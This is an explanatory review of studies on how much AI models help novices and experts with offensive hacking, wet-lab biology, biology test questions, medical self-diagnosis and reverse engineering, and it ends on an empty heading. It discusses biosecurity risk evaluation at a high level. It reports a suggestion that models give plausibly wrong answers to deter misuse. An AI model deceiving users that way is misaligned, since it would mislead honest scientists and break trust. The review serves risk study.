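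A larger experiment also found that chatbots gave less skilled people little help. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 157 people below expert level to work with or without AI models from 2025. The gains in completing whole attacks were mostly too small to distinguish from chance, and almost everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI. The models refused some requests from half of the people assigned to use them.

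*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) returned to the same challenges with agents available in April 2026. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour. The people running it needed no knowledge of hacking and did little beyond dealing with processes that had hung.

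## How far does AI carry a beginner in a real laboratory?

An AI hacking agent can run a command and read the result within seconds. In most biology laboratories, a model cannot carry out a step or observe the result itself. Somebody has to move the liquid, notice that the cells look wrong and describe what they see, and the model has only that description to work from. A beginner may handle the liquid badly, miss the problem with the cells, or describe it in a way that misleads the model.

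Much of what a trained biologist does at the bench relies on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) describes several forms of it. Somatic knowledge is muscle memory, such as a steady hand with a pipette. Weak tacit knowledge is judgment that experts could write down but usually haven't. Communal knowledge belongs to a group whose members have worked out together how to do something. A model might pass on some of the unwritten judgment, since experts leave traces of it in papers and forums, but a beginner can't acquire muscle memory by reading.

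Jia and colleagues, of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, think people overstate this barrier. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one. Learning to run a procedure in the right order and spot common failures takes weeks to months, and only learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. They add that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022 alone, so basic competence can't be very rare. The learning times are the judgments of experienced scientists, not measurements. Most of those graduates had teachers, and it is less clear what a beginner can learn with only a chatbot for help.

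### An objection from 2024

Before anyone had published a large trial, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues argued in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) that the worry about chatbots and biological weapons was greater than the evidence justified. They reviewed the few experiments then available, in which participants used chatbots to gather information or plan an attack. Two of these, with 45 and 100 participants, compared AI plus the internet with the internet alone, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from adding AI.

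Peppin and colleagues argued that information is only an early stage of an attack. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access, so the chance of an attack might stay low even with better information. They knew of no study linking a chatbot's help to any of the later, physical steps.

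The findings about chatbots are out of date because they concern models from 2023 and 2024. The claim that a person can fail despite good instructions is less dated, and researchers could test it by putting beginners in a laboratory.

### Ten beginners at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an early attempt to measure how much AI helps beginners with lab work. The researchers recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had never worked in a wet lab, and asked them to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein, which takes about three days. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet.

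On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. With groups this small, chance would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about one time in four. After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes. The paper gives the total for the group without AI as three, but also reports that only one more person in that group succeeded on the second attempt, which would make two.

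Experts briefly helped participants in both groups who got stuck, so nobody depended entirely on the AI or the internet. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study a pilot and say only that the results are consistent with AI improving people's skills.

The researchers' observations of the volunteers are more useful than the scores. In preparatory work, the researchers had tried a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, expecting untrained people to prefer it. The volunteers found it distracting and went back to text. Its instructions also kept including a step to press a red button on machines that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to fix this, but people complained that its answers were too long and that sifting through them slowed the work.

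### 153 beginners over eight weeks

Active Site, a research nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the largest trial so far, from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the results.

The participants were 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They were not a cross-section of the public. Four-fifths were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Those who took a test of non-verbal reasoning averaged about 115, on a scale where the average is 100.

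Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using AI before learning which group they were in.

Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in all. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. They had a goal for each of five tasks but no procedures, and were trained only in safety. They chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The assessors didn't know which participants had used AI.

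The tasks represented the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues used low-risk materials and kept the tasks unconnected, so that no participant could combine the products into something dangerous. They mainly measured how many people completed all three core tasks: cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), DNA assembly, and production of a harmless virus.

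| Task | Succeeded with AI and internet | Succeeded with internet only | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | +4.2 |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | +13.6 |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% | −2.8 |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | +6.3 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | +3.8 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 |

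Four people with AI and five people without it completed the core sequence, so the groups differed by only one success.

The last row looks inconsistent with the others, since the AI group did better at two of the three core tasks. If success at each task had been independent, 2.0% of the AI group and 1.2% of the internet group would have completed the sequence. The actual rates were several times higher in both groups, partly because nobody could attempt virus production without first succeeding at cell culture, and probably also because the same capable people succeeded at several tasks. The result for the full sequence therefore mostly reflects how a handful of the best participants did, and a few of them happened to be in the internet group.

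Cell culture gave the clearest sign of a benefit. If AI made no difference, a gap in its favour as large as the one observed would arise about six times in a hundred. Among the 128 people who attended almost every session, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it, a gap that chance would produce between two and three times in a hundred. But Hong and colleagues tested five tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. If the tests were independent, there would be roughly a one-in-eight chance that at least one would give a result as strong as the one among these 128 people by luck.

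Cell culture depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills people usually learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the beginners in the internet group, who had no AI or teacher, managed it within eight weeks. This supports Jia's view that determined people can pick up basic laboratory skills quite quickly.

People with AI also got further into the tasks they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the AI group (Active Site's plain-language summary counts 16 of 17). These results aren't independent, because someone who never starts a task can't complete any of its steps. In a statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped people advance was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. In cell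 culture, the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

Whether this progress matters depends on what stops people at the last step. In DNA assembly, the AI group led at every step except the last, where it fell slightly behind. So a model may help more people reach the hardest step without helping more of them complete it.

### What the intervals rule out

The AI group's completion rate for the core sequence was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. By itself, this headline result provides very little evidence about whether AI helped, because the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters and also with AI raising it to more than two and a half times the internet group's.

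The trial had little statistical power because few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and even the specialists and forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and would have missed a tripling about one time in four.

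To get more from the data, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences in task difficulty and individual ability. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than one planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplies a beginner's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, which means there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies in that range if the model's assumptions hold.

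Based on the interval, a fivefold gain at a typical task is very unlikely, but it is still possible that AI doubled people's performance or made it somewhat worse. The same analysis put the probability that AI helps at all at about 86%.

For the core sequence, the pooled estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. At the top of that range, AI would raise a 6.6% completion rate to about 15%. An increase that large would matter a good deal if many people were trying, so a finding of "no significant difference" isn't reassuring by itself.

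These limits also apply only to an average beginner working alone with the models of mid-2025. The most skilful users might exceed them, and so might people with better tools built around the same models. In a post for the AI evaluator METR (2026), Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, gives both as reasons such trials may underestimate the real risk. Righetti still thinks the trial points to a lower risk than most experts had inferred from the models' high scores on written biology tests.

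The UK government's AI Security Institute reached a more worrying conclusion from its own laboratory studies. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that novices with a model "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks". It also judged models more helpful than PhD-level experts at working out why an experiment had failed. This may not conflict with Active Site's findings, since some of its novices with AI also succeeded at hard tasks. Some without AI did too, so success with AI doesn't by itself show that the AI helped.

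### Where the help went wrong

People in the AI group used the models heavily, sending an average of 23 messages a day. Yet both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Participants could choose among models from three companies, which may have split the votes for AI. The preference still makes sense, because a video can show how cloudy a liquid should look or how to hold a tube, which text conveys poorly.

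Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI also grew less confident in its help, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues think the decline in confidence came from the models' shortcomings rather than general discouragement.

Wrong answers were part of the trouble. The models handled step-by-step instructions for cell culture fairly well but often made mistakes with DNA assembly, which required them to analyse genetic sequences and recommend specific materials. People with AI asked for their first materials sooner than the internet group but were no quicker to ask for the right ones. The participants often missed errors that a trained biologist might have caught.

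Poor use of the models may also have played a part. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a photo, although a photo can show what a beginner can't put into words. But those who uploaded more photos, or used the models more overall, were not clearly more successful at cell culture, so there is little evidence that heavier use would have been enough.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, examined the failures more closely in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They used the AI group's chats and laboratory notebooks to reconstruct what people had done in the DNA task. The original analysis had counted 56 people as requesting the right materials, but many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones.

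| What happened to the 77 people with AI in the DNA task | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong materials in their last attempt | 27 |
| Used the right materials but the wrong method | 4 |
| Used the right materials and method but failed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people therefore began lab work with a workable plan, and 12 of them, or 41%, succeeded. On the original count, the rate would have been 21%. The higher rate may overstate how well beginners in general would do, because people who chose correctly were probably more capable or more careful than the rest. But if all 60 who requested materials had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12.

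The results of the DNA task complicate the objection that information was never the main barrier. Thirty-one people chose the wrong materials or method, a step that required no manual skill, and 17 failed with a sound plan. The beginners had plenty of information, but much of it was wrong, and they couldn't tell. An accurate model could remove that obstacle without improving their manual skills.

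The rest of the objection is stronger. Most people with a sound plan still failed to carry it out in the laboratory. Active Site gave everyone a working laboratory and a stock of materials, so the trial can't show whether AI helps people obtain them. Participants also didn't have to combine the tasks into one project, where an unnoticed mistake in one task could spoil the next. Completion rates were low even though the trial was easier than a real attempt in these respects, but a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks.

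### When trained scientists do the handling

OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an experiment in which trained scientists carried out a model's ideas. Working with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company, OpenAI asked GPT-5 to improve a routine procedure for copying DNA. GPT-5 proposed a batch of changes, the scientists tried them and reported the results, and GPT-5 used those results to propose the next batch. The scientists answered its questions but offered no suggestions.

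From the same amount of DNA, the best combination produced 79 times as many correct copies as the standard procedure. One simple change gave a 36-fold gain by itself, while a more inventive one gave a 2.6-fold gain. OpenAI repeated the final tests three times.

The figure of 79 measures the improvement in the procedure, not in the scientists' skill. No comparison group tried to improve the procedure without GPT-5, so the experiment can't show how much the scientists would have achieved alone. The early rounds also relied on single measurements, and many of the most promising changes did less well when the scientists tested them again. OpenAI says the gains are specific to its set-up.

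GPT-5 made plenty of poor suggestions here too, but skilled people could carry each one out properly and learn within a day or two whether it had worked. A bad suggestion took up one place in a batch. Beginners at Active Site, by contrast, could lose weeks because they had to work out whether the advice or their own technique was at fault.

OpenAI and its partners also tried a robot in place of the scientists. The robot reproduced the relative benefit of one of GPT-5's changes but yielded about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as people did. On this evidence, a robot could already help compare procedures but was a poor substitute for a skilled person.

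An operator who lacks laboratory skill might try to hire it. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the Active Site trial, describes a novice who uses AI to design an experiment and then has trained staff or an automated commercial laboratory carry it out. This would remove most of the manual difficulties that stopped Active Site's participants and make the models' strength on computer-based biology tests more useful. The commentary calls this possibility relatively unexplored and recommends that researchers test it. The novice would still have to judge the design and find a laboratory willing to do the work, and trained staff might recognise a dangerous order and refuse it.

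### What newer models may change

The results of a laboratory trial go out of date quickly. In a post for METR, Righetti notes that companies launched four leading models while the Active Site trial was running, and proposes repeating such trials about every six months. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, roughly as much as building a leading set of biology test questions. Righetti thinks people able to run a trial are scarcer than money, as this one took a team of four more than a year.

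The SecureBio and RAND analysis is the best clue to what a repeat would find. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly worded questions much better. Both changes should help beginners more than experts, who can reword a question and reject a bad answer. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described uplift trials with more advanced models as future work, and they say only that such trials could find a larger effect.

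To give better advice, a model must also correctly interpret what happened in the experiment. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine tasks in which models interpret raw laboratory data, including failed experiments and ambiguous images. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol but that models still fall short in some areas. The test is closer to a beginner's daily problems than a written exam is. But the models receive data that someone has already collected, whereas a beginner may photograph the wrong thing or forget to record what they changed.

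Automation could reduce the need for a person to do laboratory work by hand. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks have let a model design experiments for an automated laboratory to run, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and direct the instruments. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that such a laboratory reduces the tacit knowledge its users need but still depends on other people's expertise to run. People built AutoDNA, prepared and replenished its supplies, and stepped in when equipment failed. Its demonstrations involved DNA and related molecules but no living cells or animals.

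The same division of work appears in *LabApprentice* (2026), a study of laboratory robots. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for the robots and instruments, while the researchers designed the experiments, operated the bench and judged the results. All of these people were specialists, and neither project measured what a beginner could do with the same equipment.

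## Why do beginners with AI often score below the AI alone?

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that AI helped novices a great deal, but that they often scored below the AI alone. The tasks were biology questions answered on a computer, which required no manual skill. A novice could paste each question into a model, copy out the answer and score about as well as the model would alone. The study appeared in February, the same month as the Active Site trial, and also used models from mid-2025.

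The researchers came from Scale AI (a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers), SecureBio and two universities. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten people with mostly non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most did one longer task, with or without AI.

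The eight benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) ranged from multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems, with a limit of an hour and a half each, to a virology design problem that could take 13 hours. People with AI could use several leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4, and compare the models' answers.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, not a ratio of the shares of answers that were right. Novices answered about 5% of questions correctly without AI and just over 17% with it, roughly three and a half times as many.

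AI raised scores on seven of the eight benchmarks. The exception was the virology design problem, where novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without it, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper behind that problem, so AI probably had less to add.

On four benchmarks, the researchers also had scores from experts who could use the internet but not AI. Novices with AI beat the experts on three, including questions about human pathogens (41% against 31%) and virology troubleshooting (28% against 22%), but scored lower on molecular biology techniques (25% against 33%). The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which makes the novices look better by comparison.

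### How far behind the models they fell

On most benchmarks with the relevant data, the highest score belonged to a model working alone.

| Benchmark | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology techniques | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (practical research skills) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 27.8% | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) |

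Ten people supplied all the novice answers in this table. Comparing novices with the best model is also slightly unfair, because researchers learn which model is best after marking the answers, while a novice has to choose a model beforehand.

The scoring also exaggerates some of the gaps. On the molecular biology and pathogen questions, an answer counted as right only if it picked out every true statement and no false ones. If a question has five statements and a model judges each correctly 90% of the time, it will get the whole question right 59% of the time. If a novice's changes lower the rate for each statement to 80%, the score drops to 33%, so fairly small mistakes can lose nearly half the model's marks.

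The novices' lead on Humanity's Last Exam is less impressive than it looks. They got five of the 18 questions they attempted right (27.8%), and one fewer would have put them about level with the best model. Some participants had also found questions from this test posted online in full, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

### Where right answers go missing

A medical trial shows more clearly how a model's knowledge can fail to reach its user. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of an illness. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what care the patient needed. Some used one of three models from 2024, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches.

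When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversations with participants, the same models mentioned one in only 66% to 73% of cases. Participants then included one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers.

Weak questions explain part of the first drop. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only some of the necessary information, though in seven of those the user supplied more later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to suggest anything else. The models also made mistakes, including giving opposite advice to two users who described nearly the same symptoms.

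The larger drop came after the model had mentioned a right answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

Incomplete questions probably mattered less in the biology study. In about 80% of cases, novices with AI asked a model directly for the answer at least once, for instance by pasting in the question. Unlike in the biology study, people with AI in the medical trial did worse than the comparison group, in this case at naming conditions. Most adults know something about common illnesses and where to look them up, whereas the biology novices had much less knowledge to rely on.

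### Trusting the model at the wrong times

Many people accept some of an AI's wrong answers and reject some of its right ones. In an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants adopted a model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they were only slightly able to tell right suggestions from wrong ones. The AI had low confidence on these questions, and people might do better on easier ones.

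Whether these habits lower or raise the score depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose it is right 80% of the time and its users accept and reject answers at the rates above. Suppose also that they find the right answer half the time after rejecting a wrong one, but always end up with a wrong answer after rejecting a right one. They lose 18 percentage points by rejecting right answers and gain 4 by rejecting wrong ones, so user and model together score about 66%. If the model is right only 20% of the time, the same habits raise the score from 20% to 31%.

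In the biology results, novices with AI scored furthest below the models alone where the models were strongest, matched them on the pathogen questions, and beat them only where the models did worst. Four benchmarks are too few to establish a rule, but these results match what Vaccaro and colleagues found across many more experiments.

Zhang and colleagues suspect too little trust explains part of the shortfall. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI, participants missed a chance to benefit from the AI 3.9% of the time and let it mislead them 1.7% of the time. Too much trust can do more damage when the AI is wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them incorrect mammogram readings. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

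Questioning the model more closely does not reliably fix this. In *Confirmation bias*, people who could question a model were no more accurate overall than the model alone. One group, which hadn't first seen arguments for both possible answers, scored 69%, significantly worse than the model. Some participants got the model to contradict itself, which generally made them less confident in its answer.

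Comparing models can help in the same way. One of the biology novices noticed that Claude and Gemini gave conflicting answers about whether water was suitable for a laboratory step, and searched elsewhere to settle the question. When two answers conflict, at least one is wrong, but the novice still has to work out which.

### Stopping too soon

Participants in the biology study recorded their best answer and their confidence every half hour. They could stop when time ran out or when they judged they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint. That judgment is hard for a novice, who may not know whether an answer still needs work.

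People using AI scored higher over time on most benchmarks, so those who stopped early probably missed some marks. On the virology design problem, their scores fell slightly over time, which suggests that people sometimes made a good answer worse by continuing to work on it. The researchers did not measure how much of the overall shortfall came from stopping early.

Overconfidence may have encouraged people to stop. Novices with AI mostly rated their confidence between 90% and 100%, but those who said they were completely certain scored only about 45%. People without AI who were equally certain scored about 35%, so AI made confidence a somewhat better guide to accuracy, but still not a good one.

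Pay may also have affected the scores. The people who answered the written questions earned $28 an hour, with no bonus for right answers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, warns that incentives can greatly affect the results of such trials, because the attackers that participants are meant to represent may be highly motivated and persistent.

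### Which habits went with better results

Zhang and colleagues catalogued 28 features of how people worked and wrote, mostly by having language models label participants' written reflections. These are the labels most directly relevant to the shortfall.

| What people with AI mentioned at least once | Share |
|---|---|
| Using a model for research | 93.5% |
| Checking a model's output | 83.1% |
| Asking a model directly for the answer | 80.5% |
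| Asking a model to explain something | 76.6% |
| Doing research without a model | 72.7% |
| Doubting which model to believe | 51.9% |
| Correcting a major error | 16.9% |
| Difficulty getting past safeguards | 10.4% |

Safeguards are unlikely to be the main cause of the shortfall, since few people mentioned trouble with them. However, the study's claim that 89.6% had little difficulty is weaker than it sounds, because that figure includes everyone whose reflections didn't mention safeguards.

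People who deferred to the models tended to score better. This is expected on tests where the models outperform their users, but deferring would be a poor strategy where the models are often wrong, as they were about DNA assembly in the Active Site trial.

Zhang and colleagues also think that more of AI's benefit came from correcting errors, and to a lesser extent consulting sources, than from explanations. They estimate that AI raised the share of responses mentioning a major correction by 37 percentage points, while independent research and reasoning barely changed. Yet participants named explanations of concepts as the most useful help in 35% of their ratings, and error detection in only 12%.

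The evidence about error correction is thin. It concerns what changed when people had AI, and doesn't establish that those who corrected more errors scored higher. The interval around the 37-point estimate runs from 6 to 67 points. In the raw data, 17% of people with AI and 10% of those without it ever mentioned a major correction. For feeling overwhelmed, the statistical estimate and the raw figures point in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues caution against comparing the groups on the raw figures, but the wide gap between those figures and the estimates is a reason to treat the estimates as leads for further research.

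### A poor user or a missing skill?

Participants may have fallen short because they used the AI poorly, in which case a trial understates what a better user could achieve. The practitioners interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* lean towards this explanation. Several said that results depend heavily on how well participants use AI, and many said that participants use it less than researchers expect.

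Bean and colleagues have suggestive evidence for this view. They replaced the human participants with a language model instructed to act as a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people using the same assistants. But the instruction can't really remove the model's medical knowledge, so they may have been better than people at recognising a right answer as well as at asking for one.

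Another possible explanation is that novices lack the expertise to recognise good output. Hong and colleagues offer this as one explanation for the modest results at Active Site, and add that novices may not know what to ask next. Some participants in the biology study had already evaluated language models or written prompts for them, so if poor technique were the whole problem, the group should have come closer to the models' scores.

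*Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) describes an older and much smaller experiment, in which 16 people used AI assistants to learn unfamiliar software. Guidelines for writing prompts made no significant difference to how they used the assistant, and they often followed its wrong instructions word for word without noticing the errors.

Some knowledge of the subject may help a lot. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In one case, 85% of the students with a model got the diagnosis right and nobody without one did. The contrast with the general public is large, but the cases and the task were different, so it's unclear how much of it came from medical training.

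On a written test, the shortfall can't be much of a barrier, because novices who score below the model can improve by copying more of its answers, which takes no expertise. The model's own score is a better guide than the novices' scores to how well a user who defers to the model could do on such tests, provided the model doesn't refuse to answer.

Copying is much less useful in a project with several stages. A novice who copies a model that scores 60% doesn't know which answers are wrong. If success depended on five independent answers of that quality, copying would get all five right about 8% of the time. Someone with the expertise to recognise the errors and ask again would do far better, so the novice's lack of expertise becomes an obstacle.

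### How to tell them apart

Some of the necessary evidence may already exist, because Scale AI's platform automatically recorded participants' messages, except those to one research tool. Researchers could search the conversations for the right answers, as Bean and colleagues did. If right answers seldom appeared, the novices' questions were at fault. If the novices received right answers but discarded them, they either didn't recognize them as right or didn't trust them.

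A simple experiment could test whether novices score lower because they fail to recognize correct answers or because they trust the models too little. Researchers would show one group of novices a mix of right and wrong model answers, so that nobody had to write a prompt, and measure how well they told them apart. A second group would follow a fixed rule, such as accepting the answer most models gave. If the second group scored higher, the first would have done better to trust the models more.

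A more direct test would be a trial that teaches one group to use AI, a second some biology, a third both and a fourth neither, and then compares all four with the models alone. A large gain from AI training would mean that existing trials understate the risk from practised users, while a large gain from biology lessons would mean that the missing expertise is a barrier. The AI lessons would have to avoid accidentally teaching biology, a problem *STREAM (ChemBio)* also raises.

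The Active Site trial can't settle the matter, because everyone received the same AI training. Previous experience with AI or biology didn't clearly change how much the models helped with cell culture, but all the participants were novices in biology, and the trial was so small that it could detect only large differences between subgroups. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to treat a single trial as evidence about one combination of users, tasks and models, because people with different experience of AI may get different results.

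The reason beginners score lower also affects which safeguards would work. Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers might deter misuse better than refusals, because a refusal prompts users to look elsewhere while a wrong answer can waste weeks of their time. They did not test this in a controlled comparison. The tactic depends on users not recognising a bad answer, so it would work better against novices than against people who know the subject. It would also mislead any honest scientist whose question the model misclassified as dangerous.

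## Who gains more from AI help, novices or experts?

Few experiments give the same task to novices and experts, each with and without AI. The clearest comparison comes from reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Defenders use it to understand malicious software, and attackers use it to look for flaws. Basque, Doria and colleagues recorded 24 novices and 24 experts doing this work for about 109 hours, and reported on them in *Decompiling the Synergy* at a security conference in February 2026.

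Participants classified themselves as novices or experts. The experts averaged six years of experience and the novices two, so these novices knew far more about their task than the beginners in the biology trials knew about theirs. Each participant analysed two programs of similar difficulty, one with AI and one without. They could read the programs but not run them. The AI models dated from 2024 and included GPT-4o.

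Each participant then explained in writing how to get at a secret that the program protected, and two researchers scored the explanation from 0 to 8. Basque and colleagues divided this score by the minutes spent to get what they call the understanding rate. With AI, the novices' rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points a minute, an increase of 98.55% when calculated from the unrounded rates. The experts' rate rose slightly, but the rise could easily be due to chance. Novices with AI were not significantly slower than experts, whether or not the experts had AI.

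The measure rewards speed as well as understanding. Someone who earns 2 points in 20 minutes has a higher rate than someone who earns all 8 in 100 minutes, but the second result is more useful to an attacker who needs to understand the whole program. Across all sessions, with and without AI, novices averaged 3.1 points and experts 4.8.

With 24 people in each group, the study could also have missed a real difference between novices with AI and experts. The novices' gain was statistically significant and the experts' was not, but this alone does not prove that novices gained more. Elsewhere the paper gives the novices' unaided rate as 0.06, which would shrink their gain to about a sixth. But the 0.06 probably includes their work with AI, because the unaided score reported with it is exactly the average of all the novices' sessions.

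### Where the AI misled people

The scoring favoured the AI because five of the 14 specific points available across the two programs were for recognising well-known algorithms. When naming the parts of a program that used such algorithms, the models were right 85% of the time, compared with 66% for people. On the other parts, the models were right 57% of the time and people 65%. Experts with AI got through four of the standard parts much faster, but they took at least three times as long on two parts unique to the program.

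Three people reported a security flaw that didn't exist, each after the AI had suggested it. They spent more than three times the average time on the relevant parts of the program. People who used the AI's flaw-finding feature more also tended to understand less, although those who were already confused may have been quicker to turn to it.

Novices' rates varied widely around their average. Five experts and five novices had the ten highest rates when using AI, and one expert and nine novices had the ten lowest. The top ten averaged 0.17 points a minute and the bottom ten 0.02. The bottom ten asked the AI about the same part of the program twice as often as the top ten. People who had used AI for this work before did no better than those who hadn't.

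### Doctoral biologists with AI

The two early biology trials that Peppin and colleagues cited included people with different levels of training, and neither found a significant benefit. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on questions about planning an attack. GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the biologists and by 0.25 for the students. At RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had teams write attack plans for *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024). One model slightly lowered the plans' scores and another slightly raised them.

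Later trials found larger effects. Anthropic has repeatedly asked people with doctoral-level training to write, but not carry out, a complete laboratory procedure for reconstructing a difficult virus. The first three results below come from its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5. The gains in the last column are calculated from the scores and ratios.

| Model | Score with AI (maximum 1) | Ratio to the internet-only group | Gain in score |
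|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 1.32 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 1.82 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 1.97 | 0.33 |

Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, the ratio barely changed, while the absolute gain grew by half. Participants in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days instead of two, and the extra time also helped the internet-only group, which kept the ratio down.

The graders also counted critical failures, which are mistakes at any of 18 points that would ruin the whole procedure. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that 12 biologists using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for 10 using Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview users also wrote significantly better procedures than people with only the internet, though that group had only six people. The best procedure still contained two critical failures, so none of the procedures would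 have worked.

A drop in the average number of failures can therefore look more impressive than it is. If failures were spread at random across the 18 points, about 0.03% of procedures would have none at an average of 6.6 failures, and about 0.7% would have none at an average of 4.3. That is a 27-fold increase, but a gain of less than one percentage point. Real failures probably cluster in the weaker procedures, which would make flawless ones more common than this estimate.

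Anthropic also lowered the threshold it treated as a warning sign. In 2025 it wrote that an average below 4.5 critical failures would be an important signal, but called that threshold very cautious and open to revision. The Mythos Preview group averaged below 4.5, but by then Anthropic was using a threshold of 1.8.

Mythos Preview, working alone with extra tools, averaged 4.0 critical failures over five runs, slightly fewer than the biologists who used it. On this written task, the biologists' doctoral training did not measurably improve on what the model did alone, much as the novices in the previous section added little on biology questions.

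### Specialists and generalists

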